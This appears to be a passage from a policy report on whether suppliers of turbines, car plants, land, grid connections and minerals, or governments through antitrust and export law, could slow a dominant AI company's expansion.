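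This kind of scarcity delays all newcomers alike, and money can partly overcome it. A rich company could pay a utility for its place in the queue, if the turbine maker agreed. It could also buy smaller turbines, which take 18 to 36 months according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026), or refurbished jet engines, which some American data centre builders already use. Refusing to sell to one company is different because the seller has to turn down the highest bidder.

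Investor.bg's *Възходът на AI принуждава европейците да плащат повече за газови турбини*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Siemens Energy could have sold more of its gas turbine capacity to data centre customers who would pay more for quick delivery. Instead, it reserved some for utilities and national energy programmes to avoid depending too much on one source of demand. Data centres account for about a quarter of its turbine demand, and it wants to keep that balance.

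Like ASML or TSMC, a turbine maker could quietly put a dominant AI company further back in the queue for profit alone. Siemens Energy expects about €35 billion in maintenance revenue over more than 20 years from some 87 GW of recent orders, or about €400 million per gigawatt. A dominant AI company that might build its own power equipment within a few years would be a poor prospect for such contracts.

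But, as with lithography machines, turning down new orders would hardly affect a company with a six-month lead. To slow it down, the maker would have to withhold machines the company or its partners had already ordered. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, has a contract with GE Vernova for just under 8 GW at one site in Ohio. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price and expects most deliveries from 2028. Breaking a contract like this would cost the maker far more than turning down a new one.

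### Turning car plants into robot plants

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a very rich company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots. He thought cars and robots contained similar components and materials. *AI 2027* compares this to the Second World War, when American carmakers switched to making weapons.

General Motors, for example, used five idle plants in the eastern United States to build two naval aircraft designed by Grumman after the US government halted civilian car production in early 1942. Grumman gave GM sample aircraft held together with temporary screws so that workers could take them apart and study them. GM's first fighter flew about eight months after the project began, and GM built more than 13,000 of these aircraft by the end of the war. Ford's better-known bomber plant at Willow Run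 was a new factory. Ford started building the plant in spring 1941, finished the first bomber there in September 1942 and reached one an hour in 1944.

The United States as a whole made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. Annual output doubled about every 16 months, or somewhat faster by weight because the aircraft got bigger. Even this rapid growth was far slower than the monthly doubling in Davidson's scenario. Machine tools were one of the worst bottlenecks, although US production of them rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942.

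Companies can set up production faster for simpler products. In March 2020, GM and a small firm called Ventec began preparing an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to make ventilators. They delivered the first ones a month later and had delivered 30,000 by the end of August.

So an AI company could plausibly get the first robots out of a converted car plant within a six-month lead. Large numbers would take longer, and several conditions were better in 1942. GM had a proven design to copy, whereas today's humanoids are still at the pilot stage. Carmakers could not sell cars then, and the government paid for much of the new machinery and promised to buy the output. A car plant's presses and paint shop are of little use for robots. Its trained workers and the machines that cut gears and wind motors are more valuable, but somebody would still have to make the millions of precise reducers that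 the robots need.

Money would not be the main difficulty. A plant that sells 200,000 cars a year at $40,000 each has sales of $8 billion. At a profit margin of 8 percent, its owner would give up $640 million a year by stopping car production, about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. The AI company would also have to pay the plant's wages and running costs.

### Who would have to agree

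An AI company that wants to use a car plant needs the owner's agreement, and some owners would gladly give it. GM stopped making cars at Lordstown, Ohio, in 2019. Foxconn later bought the plant and sold it in 2025 for $375 million to SoftBank, which plans to make data centre equipment there with Foxconn. Many car plants around the world are half-empty, so one carmaker's refusal would not matter much.

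Workers have more say over plants in some countries than in others. At Volkswagen, their representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which must approve a new or relocated plant by a two-thirds majority. The state of Lower Saxony also has 20 percent of the shareholder votes, enough to block major decisions. American car workers have no such veto, but in 2023 their union won the right to strike over plant closures. Secure, better-paid work would probably win over most workforces for a while, unless they expected to be replaced by what they were building.

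National governments can review a takeover, and local governments control building permits. Buying an existing plant avoids many of the local obstacles, because the site already has the industrial zoning, roads and grid connection that a new site lacks.

### Land and grid connections

Before a company chooses a site, it can treat local authorities much like interchangeable suppliers, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and many want the tax revenue. Once it has bought land and started planning, only one county can grant the permit and usually only one utility can provide the connection. The company would have to move the project to replace either.

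Loudoun County in Virginia has more than 250 data centres, the largest cluster in the world. Until 2025, the county had to approve new ones automatically in many zones if the plans met its rules. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* (2025) reports that the Board of Supervisors ended this in March 2025, so new projects now need public hearings and a vote. On 17 November 2026 the board went further, voting 7–1 for a pause that also covers electrical substations.

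Accounts of Loudoun County's data center pause differ. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County board approves 10-month pause on new data center applications* describes ten months without new applications. Cornfield's *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026) gives the length as twelve months. Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026) gives up to twelve, but reports that developers can still apply and that the board is only postponing final votes, which could affect 33 active applications. It also reports that the pause excludes projects county staff can approve on their own. That fits the county attorney's July advice, reported in Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), that Virginia law generally forbids moratoria and that a pause probably couldn't cover such projects.

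Loudoun County's attorney warned that ending the protection for projects the county had already exempted from the 2025 rules could cost $60 million in litigation, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders table debate over data center approvals*.

Loudoun's supervisors win residents' approval by stopping new data centres, while the county keeps the tax revenue from existing ones, which make up 38 percent of its tax base. The suppliers in earlier examples had no such reward for refusing. This reward helps explain why so many local authorities have acted at about the same time without agreeing to do so. Prince William County, next door, rejected a campus of nearly 2,000 acres by 8 votes to 0, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. Montgomery County, Maryland, stopped issuing permits for data centres of 25 megawatts or more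 for 18 months, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Near Frankfurt, the American firm Edgeconnex dropped a data centre after a citizens' group opposed its gas plant, according to *Siemens Energy-Aktie fester*.

Local authorities can also delay the grid equipment that supplies power. In June 2026, Prince William County's supervisors postponed a decision on a switching station by 90 days, although the utility, Dominion Energy, warned that rejecting it could lead to brownouts (Potomac Local's *Prince William Supervisors Defer Vint Hill Switching Station Decision Amid Resident Concerns* (2026)). Dominion no longer confirms early in a project that it will have enough power, according to Potomac Local's *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026). A developer may therefore spend heavily on a site before knowing when it will get electricity.

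These vetoes are poorly suited to stopping one dominant company. A pause in Loudoun applies to everyone and leaves existing data centres running, so it may do more harm to a rival that still has to build than to a leader that already has its capacity. Supervisors vote on each new project, so they can single out one company. But zoning law concerns how an owner uses the land, so a rejection based on the tenant's power in the AI industry would be hard to defend in court. The applicant is also often a developer that has not disclosed who the tenant will be.

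## Mined and refined raw materials

Every transformer, cable and motor that a dominant AI company buys contains copper, and many of the motors also contain rare earths. These metals are cheap compared with the equipment they go into. By Atradius' figures, world exports of goods that support AI totaled $3.1 trillion in 2024, of which raw materials and chemicals made up only $48 billion, or about 1.5 percent. Kokotajlo listed raw materials, along with robots and manufacturing, as things whose sellers would be hard to coordinate. He was probably right about mining companies, but ore must be refined before use, and for several metals nearly all the refineries are in China.

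### Four very different markets

The output figures below are the US Geological Survey's estimates for 2025, from Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026) and Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026). The concentration scores are Akimitsu's, except for helium's, which is calculated from Goodin's figures.

| Material | World output in 2025 | Largest producers | HHI by country |
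|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, mined | 23 million tonnes | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12% | 1,206 |
| Copper, refined | 29 million tonnes | China 48%, Congo 10%, Chile 6% | 2,584 |
| Rare earths, mined | 390,000 tonnes | China 69%, US 13%, Australia 7% | 5,054 |
| Rare earths, refined | No official figure | China about 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium | 900 tonnes | China 99% | 9,804 |
| Helium | About 32,000 tonnes | US 43%, Qatar 33%, Russia 9% | About 3,050 |

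No company mines as much as a tenth of the world's copper, and the United States has 26 copper mines. Refineries also process scrap, which is partly why they produce more copper than mines do. Rare earths, a family of 17 metals, come from far fewer firms. Two state-owned groups held all of China's published mining quota in 2024, and MP Materials in California and Lynas in Australia mine more than half of the rare earths produced outside China. Chinese aluminium companies produce nearly all the world's gallium, which they recover from the liquid used to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Helium comes from natural gas wells, and a few industrial gas companies, such as Linde and Air Liquide, distribute most of it.

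Data centres need only a small part of this output. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* quotes International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts that new data centres in 2030 would need the equivalent of 2 percent of 2024 world demand for copper, 3 percent for rare earths and 11 percent for gallium. The copper comes to 512,000 tonnes, but other analysts think data centres already use that much. Kpler (2026), a commodity data firm, puts their 2026 use at about 500,000 tonnes, and Morgan Stanley at 740,000, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). The gallium would come to about 93 tonnes if 2024 demand matched output. There seems to be no similar estimate for helium, but chipmaking, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for 17 percent of helium use in the United States.

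Copper buyers have the most to fall back on in a shortage. At the end of 2025, American producers, users and metal exchanges held 450,000 tonnes of refined copper, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Recycled metal supplies about a third of world use, and aluminium can replace copper in power cables.

Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. The usual alternative, a ferrite magnet, is about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect fewer than 5 percent of old magnets. Manufacturers can use less rare-earth material, though. Akimitsu cites a US government estimate that if prices doubled, the amount of heavy rare earths in certain magnets would fall by about 43 percent.

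American gallium users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about nine weeks' supply. An AI company's processors are made of silicon, but gallium is used in some of the chips that convert power for its servers and some of the lasers that carry data between them. Server makers could probably go back to silicon power chips, which waste more electricity, so a gallium shortage might make new data centres less efficient without stopping their construction.

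Helium is the hardest of the four to stockpile, because the liquid slowly boils away in its containers. The United States stores some as gas in underground caverns in Texas. Nothing can replace it for cooling below about −256 °C. Chip factories also use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and they could recycle more of it.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

The leading country's average share of refining for the main energy minerals reached a record 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. Akimitsu scored several minerals at three stages, starting with reserves, the ore that would be profitable to extract at current prices.

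| Material | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The score rises at each stage for all four, so Akimitsu calls the concentration "built, not found". China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. Brazil has a quarter of the rare-earth reserves but mined only about 2,000 tonnes in 2025. The United States was a close second to China in rare-earth production in the mid-1990s, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), and it still has the deposits.

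Gallium is the clearest case, because bauxite all over the world contains it. Western plants produce about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate material between bauxite and aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in the bauxite they process. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016, when cheaper Chinese gallium became available.

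Refineries can import ore, so they don't have to be near mines. Cheap power, large scale and experienced staff matter more, and a country that builds many refineries gets better at running them. A dominant producer can also cut its prices until a newcomer fails, which makes investors wary of financing newcomers.

Copper smelters turn ore concentrate into metal. According to the IEA, China has accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in world copper smelting since 2005, and its share of capacity has risen from about 15 percent to 50 percent. Mines normally pay smelters a fee for each tonne they process, but so many smelters are competing for concentrate that the benchmark fee for 2026 was zero. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70 percent of capacity in 2025. If some of them close, the world will also lose the minor metals they recover as by-products.

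Geology explains more of the concentration in rare-earth supply than in gallium supply. The concentration score for rare-earth reserves is already well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. That score combines light and heavy rare earths, and most of the heavy ones come from clays in southern China and Burma. Reserve estimates also depend partly on how thoroughly people have looked for ore, so low concentration in reserves doesn't reflect geology alone.

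### What a new refinery takes

The IEA estimates that a refinery outside the leading country costs between 20 percent and over 150 percent more to build, and about 50 percent more to run. Diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost around $60 billion over ten years. That is a large sum for a mining company but less than Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026.

An AI company could afford these plants, but it would struggle to build them quickly. According to figures Akimitsu cites, a new mine typically starts producing at least ten years after the ore is discovered, including four or five years of construction. He expects refineries to be even slower, although that probably depends on the metal. The Australian company Iluka won a government loan for a rare-earth refinery in 2022 and planned to open it in 2027, with a budget of up to A$1.8 billion.

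Equipment is also scarce. Only one or two specialised suppliers equip the plants that make ultra-pure gallium, and only one firm outside China sells the equipment for a key process that improves magnets. Once operators have the equipment, they need time to adjust the process until the product passes customers' tests. Very capable AI might shorten this step considerably. Refineries also need sulphuric acid, which became scarce in 2026 after war in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies and China curbed its acid exports.

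Governments are funding some new capacity. Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) reports that the US Department of War lent the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California $150 million to build a plant for separating heavy rare earths. But according to the IEA, the projects planned outside the leading producers could by 2035 mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year, refine under 40,000, and turn only about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets.

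New gallium capacity should come sooner, because an alumina plant needs only an extra recovery unit to produce it. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes one such project at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. The project's planned capacity is 100 tonnes a year, which is about a ninth of world output and more than all the data centres in the IEA's forecast would need.

### Why a copper producer can hardly refuse one buyer

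A copper mine sells concentrate to a smelter or a trader, not to an AI company. A refinery turns the metal into plates of almost pure copper, a mill makes the plates into rod, a cable maker buys the rod, and a building contractor buys the cable. By then nobody can tell which mine the copper came from, because refiners mix metal from many sources and plates of the same grade are interchangeable.

Exchanges make it even harder to identify the final user. A producer can deliver copper to a warehouse approved by the London Metal Exchange and receive a warrant, a document that gives its holder the right to 25 tonnes of metal. Brokers trade these warrants, and a clearing house stands between each buyer and seller. To keep its copper from one final user, a mining company would have to stop using the exchange and persuade every trader, mill and cable maker it supplied to impose the same restriction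 on their own customers.

Suppose one AI company needs 15 percent of the copper that goes into data centres. Using Morgan Stanley's higher estimate, that is 111,000 tonnes a year, or about 4,400 warrants. It equals 6.5 percent of the refined copper that the United States imported in 2025, and 0.4 percent of world refinery output. At the average price for the first half of 2026, about $13,070 a tonne, it would cost $1.5 billion. The company's buyer's index is:

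29 million ÷ 111,000 ≈ 261

The company would run short of copper only if sellers of 99.6 percent of the world's supply refused to sell to it. If China withheld all the copper it refines, the index would still be 135. Copper stocks in the United States at the end of 2025 could have supplied the company for four years.

Copper could, however, limit the company's physical expansion if it grows as fast as Davidson imagines. If its needs doubled every month, after eight months it would want all the refined copper in the world, and mines could not keep up even if their owners wanted to. Kpler estimates that data centres use about as much copper as world consumption grows by in a year, which is already a sign of strain. This limit would come from the total amount of copper available, so it would affect a rival too.

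Helium sellers have more control over who gets their product. Helium isn't traded on an exchange, it travels in special insulated containers, and the few companies that distribute it know their customers. They also have experience with rationing. In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted production in Qatar, which provides a third of the world's supply. The American distributor Airgas declared force majeure, which excuses a seller from contracts it can't fulfil, and about 200 containers were stuck in the region, according to The Oregon Group. A distributor rationing helium could quietly give one chip factory less, but this would affect all of that factory's customers. Like ASML, it would therefore have trouble targeting a single AI company.

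### China's licences and bans

A government can identify the final user by requiring exporters to name it. China did this in August 2023, when it introduced export licences for gallium and germanium. Exporters had to name a committed user, which made it hard for foreign traders to rebuild their stocks, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). In 2024 China extended the licences to antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. That December it banned exports of all three to the United States in retaliation for American limits on chip technology.

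| Measure | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of these metals to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force, with general licences for some exporters |
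| Wider rare-earth controls, covering goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States in November 2025 and extended the suspension a year later, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports. In a separate announcement, it extended the pause on its wider rare-earth controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that Beijing has paused the restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its export control system. China can therefore reinstate the ban at short notice.

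The controls had a large effect on prices. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. According to the IEA, by 2026 gallium and the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium cost almost three times as much. These price gaps would close if exporters could easily evade the licences, because anyone who got gallium from China to Europe could keep up to 80 percent of the selling price.

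China's ban on exports to the United States had much less effect on the quantity of gallium. The United States imported an estimated 25 tonnes of gallium metal in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, though the ban was in force for over ten months of the year. The average price rose by about 30 percent. Some of this metal may have arrived after the ban was suspended. But even before the ban, American buyers got most of their gallium indirectly, with Canada, Japan and Germany supplying two thirds of it between 2021 and 2024. Of these three countries, only Japan still produced new gallium, and very little, so the rest was presumably scrap or metal originally produced in China.

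Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) confirms that the ban caused shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. Rerouting was even more evident for antimony. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the first five months of the ban, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. China had forbidden such transfers but had trouble policing them outside its borders.

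The rare-earth licences of April 2025 caused more immediate harm. Some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production because they could not get magnets. Johnston estimates that American imports of heavy rare earths still rose from 74 tonnes in 2024 to 100 tonnes in 2025, but a full year's total can hide several bad months. Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three consecutive months and then jumped by 75 percent between September and October, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). For an AI company with a six-month lead, an interruption of that length would matter more than the annual figure.

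In October 2025, China announced rules to stop leakage through third countries. Foreign firms would have needed Beijing's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1 percent of certain Chinese rare earths by value, or goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Officials would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. The IEA estimates that full enforcement could have put production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China at risk. China suspended the rules within weeks as part of a trade truce, so nobody knows whether it could have enforced them against foreign manufacturers that lied.

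### Earlier embargoes and cartels

The best-known attempt by governments to withhold a commodity from named buyers began in October 1973, when Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel. The exporters also cut their total output, although Iraq refused to join the cuts. The embargo failed to isolate its targets because the international oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that were not under the embargo and non-Arab oil to those that were. The shortage therefore affected friends and enemies about equally. The output cuts did work, and the official price of oil roughly quadrupled in three months. The exporters lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

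Copper exporters hoped to repeat the oil producers' success. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) had founded a council known by its French initials, CIPEC, in 1967. When the price of copper more than halved in 1974, the members agreed to cut their exports by 10 percent and later by 15 percent, but the price stayed low. Large producers such as the United States and Canada were not members, stocks were high, and buyers could use scrap. The members also badly needed the income, and Chile soon preferred to expand its mines. CIPEC could not make copper scarce, and it never tried to cut off a particular buyer, which would have been harder.

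The International Tin Council lasted longer. From 1956 it brought together the governments of producing and consuming countries, bought tin when the price was low, and sometimes limited exports. For almost thirty years it kept the price from collapsing. But the high price encouraged Brazil, which was not a member, to open new mines, and drinks companies switched to aluminium cans. In October 1985 the council ran out of money with debts of about £900 million. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for more than three years, and the price roughly halved.

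Each of these groups had important competitors. China had almost no competitors in rare earths in September 2010, when Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japanese manufacturers got by on stocks and on metal that arrived by other routes, and Japan later lent money to Lynas to develop a supply outside China. Losing shipments from a near-monopoly for two months did not seriously hurt Japan, but Japan was a whole country with large stocks.

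Congo produces 73 percent of the world's cobalt, and its export restrictions were the main reason the price rose by around 130 percent between January 2025 and April 2026. It controls a larger share of cobalt than CIPEC's members ever controlled of copper, and it can restrict exports without anyone else's agreement. But a quota raises the price for every buyer, and a rich AI company would be among the last to be priced out.

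### What China could withhold from one company

An AI company responsible for 15 percent of the gallium that data centres need would require about 14 tonnes a year. That amount would fill only 2.4 cubic metres and cost $8 million at the average American import price of $580 a kilogram. In theory, China could leave the company short by withholding its gallium, because Japan and Russia produce only 9 tonnes, which gives an index of 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64.

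But the company could probably get around this. Closed plants outside China still have the capacity to produce an estimated 100 tonnes of gallium a year, seven times what the company needs. Two years' supply for the company would cost about $16 million, although China's rule about named users would slow the purchase. American importers brought in 25 tonnes in 2025, mostly while a ban was in force. The company also buys gallium only as part of power supplies and optical equipment, whose makers would apply for the licence, so China would have to trace the gallium through several firms to identify the company as the final customer.

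Rare earths give Beijing better leverage because China also makes almost 95 percent of the world's permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. A magnet's size, shape and strength suit a particular motor, so a trader cannot swap one magnet for another as easily as one copper plate for another. A company building its own robots would also have to order magnets in large numbers, either under its own name or through a motor maker that officials could question. China has already made Tesla apply for a licence for such magnets. It could delay an application like this for six months without announcing a ban.

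Kokotajlo's claim therefore holds for the firms that sell raw materials. No single copper producer could affect an AI company by refusing to sell to it, and even a large group of producers would find it nearly impossible to do so. The claim fails for rare earths, because a single government can delay a named buyer's orders on its own authority. Such delays would most affect a company that is low on stocks and rushing to build robots, and would have little effect on one whose data centres are already running.

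## Who could lawfully organise a refusal

If all three HBM makers refused to sell to an AI company that had no supply agreement, the company would run short of HBM, but an agreement among the makers to refuse would probably be illegal. Competition law exists largely to stop competing sellers from acting together, and it makes few exceptions for good motives. A supplier that decides alone has much more freedom. Governments have the most freedom because they can order a refusal by law, but they have been slow to coordinate with each other.

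### When competitors agree not to sell

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification. A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can also be illegal per se if the boycotters have market power or control something the victim needs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would meet both conditions. But the victim is typically a competitor of the boycotters, and courts might be more lenient when it is a customer.

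In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a group that had boycotted its own customer. In 1983, lawyers who regularly defended poor people in Washington, D.C., at public expense agreed to stop until the city paid them more. The criminal courts could hardly function without them, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The Court held that the lawyers had fixed prices, which was illegal per se even if the old fees were too low. The lawyers had argued that the boycott was political speech, but the Court refused to protect it because they were seeking more money for themselves.

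Eight years earlier, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court had held in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of a boycott. Black residents of a Mississippi county had begun boycotting white-owned shops in 1966 to demand racial equality, and the merchants had sued them for lost business. The Court explained that states have broad power to regulate economic activity but no comparable right to prohibit peaceful political activity.

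Suppliers refusing a dominant AI company would probably look more like the lawyers. If they feared that the company would later replace them, they would be protecting their own income. If they sincerely thought no company should have so much power, they would be closer to the Mississippi boycotters, but they would still be competing sellers with money at stake, and a judge might not believe them. Arguing that they were preventing a monopoly would not help much either. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. It said that even if the copying was illegal, the designers could not use a boycott to stop it.

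Safety is not a promising defence either. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation.

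A victim of an illegal boycott can claim three times its losses and collect the whole sum from any one of the boycotters. If a refusal cost the AI company $10 billion, Micron could in principle owe $30 billion by itself. But the Washington lawyers won their raise in two weeks, and the Supreme Court ruled against them six years later. An illegal refusal could therefore still last long enough to erase a six-month lead, unless a judge ordered the suppliers to resume sales while the case continued.

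European law leads to much the same result. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission normally treats a collective boycott as illegal without proof of harm. In 1998 the Commission fined ten makers of insulated heating pipes about €92 million for a cartel that had, among other things, tried to cut off a Swedish competitor's supplies. The treaty allows agreements that improve production or technology, share the benefits with consumers, restrict competition no more than necessary and preserve real competition. A refusal intended to stop one company becoming too powerful doesn't fit those conditions well.

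Firms at different steps of the supply chain have a better chance of organising a refusal lawfully. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule for boycotts to an agreement between a buyer and a supplier. If TSMC and Nvidia agreed to keep chips from one AI company, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and at least hear their justification. But if TSMC also recruited Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each on the understanding that the others would join, a court could treat those three cloud companies as competitors who had agreed among themselves.

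### One supplier acting alone

American law lets a business choose its own customers, a principle the Supreme Court set out in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate. The exception is a refusal meant to create or preserve a monopoly. In 1951 the Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that had turned away advertisers because they also used a new local radio station.

This exception could matter to ASML if it refused to sell to an AI company that was planning to build its own lithography machines, because the company could argue that ASML was protecting its monopoly. The argument would be weaker if the AI company only wanted to make chips, since it would not be competing with ASML. So ASML's strongest commercial reason for refusing is also the one most likely to get it into legal trouble. Google faces less legal risk if it declines to sell its TPU chips to a competing AI company, because American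 courts have been reluctant since 2004 to make firms help their rivals.

European law limits a dominant supplier's right to refuse sales more strictly. In 1974 the EU's highest court ruled against Commercial Solvents, which planned to make a drug itself and so had stopped selling the raw material to an existing drug maker. In 1978 the court held that a dominant firm cannot cut off a long-standing customer that is placing ordinary orders. TSMC could rely on these cases if ASML stopped supplying it, provided the refusal affected trade within the EU. An AI company ordering machines for its first chip factory would have a harder test to meet because it would be a new customer. The European Commission can fine a firm that breaks these rules up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales.

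Several suppliers may also lawfully refuse for their own reasons, even if each can see what the others are doing, which is why the lawsuit over memory output in 2016 and 2017 failed. During a shortage, each memory maker could decide on its own to give the AI company a smaller allocation. Because the makers would have to avoid discussing it, none could be sure the others would hold out.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

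AI companies encountered the same law in September 2026, when their leaders spoke publicly about slowing AI progress. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

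Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis joined an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals the day he made them. The complaint also cites a statement that senior employees of several AI companies had signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

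Officials showed little enthusiasm for an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes the exemption the companies requested from Congress and regulators as broad. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern.

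The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection. Almost all opposed a formal exemption, though several wanted the agencies to publish guidance or review specific proposals in advance. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that weighing safety against lost competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and might conflict with the engineers' case. The group was small and the Chamber did not identify who said what, but the answers are close to what the officials said.

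Suppliers could expect even less sympathy than the AI companies, which proposed to restrain themselves for everyone's safety. A joint refusal to sell would target a single company, and one that could afford excellent lawyers. Guidance from the agencies would not protect suppliers from a private lawsuit. Publicly endorsing each other's refusals could also be used against them, since the plaintiffs in the September complaint rely largely on public statements.

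Felstead finds a joint pause more defensible if each AI company signs a separate contract with the same auditor than if the companies agree with each other directly. The auditor would test models and trigger pauses. Suppliers could copy this by each promising an auditor to stop deliveries if the dominant company failed a test. A court might still treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the suppliers, because each would sign on the assumption that the others had too.

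Suppliers would be safer asking the government to act. They may lobby together even for selfish reasons, and the Washington lawyers were free to campaign for higher fees as long as they kept working. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since firms that obey the same law are not conspiring. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement between firms. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives firms a defence against antitrust claims if they act under such an agreement and the government has approved it for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared an emergency. The agreement was meant to increase supply, so using the same law to withhold goods from a customer would be hard to justify.

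In late 2026 the White House did not seem inclined to organise such a refusal. At a lunch on 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies adopted an accord promising internal controls and voluntary outside audits. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an approving opinion column, noted that the companies did not get their slowdown.

### Keeping chip machines from China

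The best-documented case of governments jointly withholding AI inputs is the attempt by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. Three governments were enough to restrict most of this equipment because their firms make nearly all the machines that are hardest to replace.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government blocks ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, under American pressure |
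| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
| January 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan agree in talks in Washington to impose similar controls |
| July 2023 | Japan begins requiring licences for 23 types of equipment |
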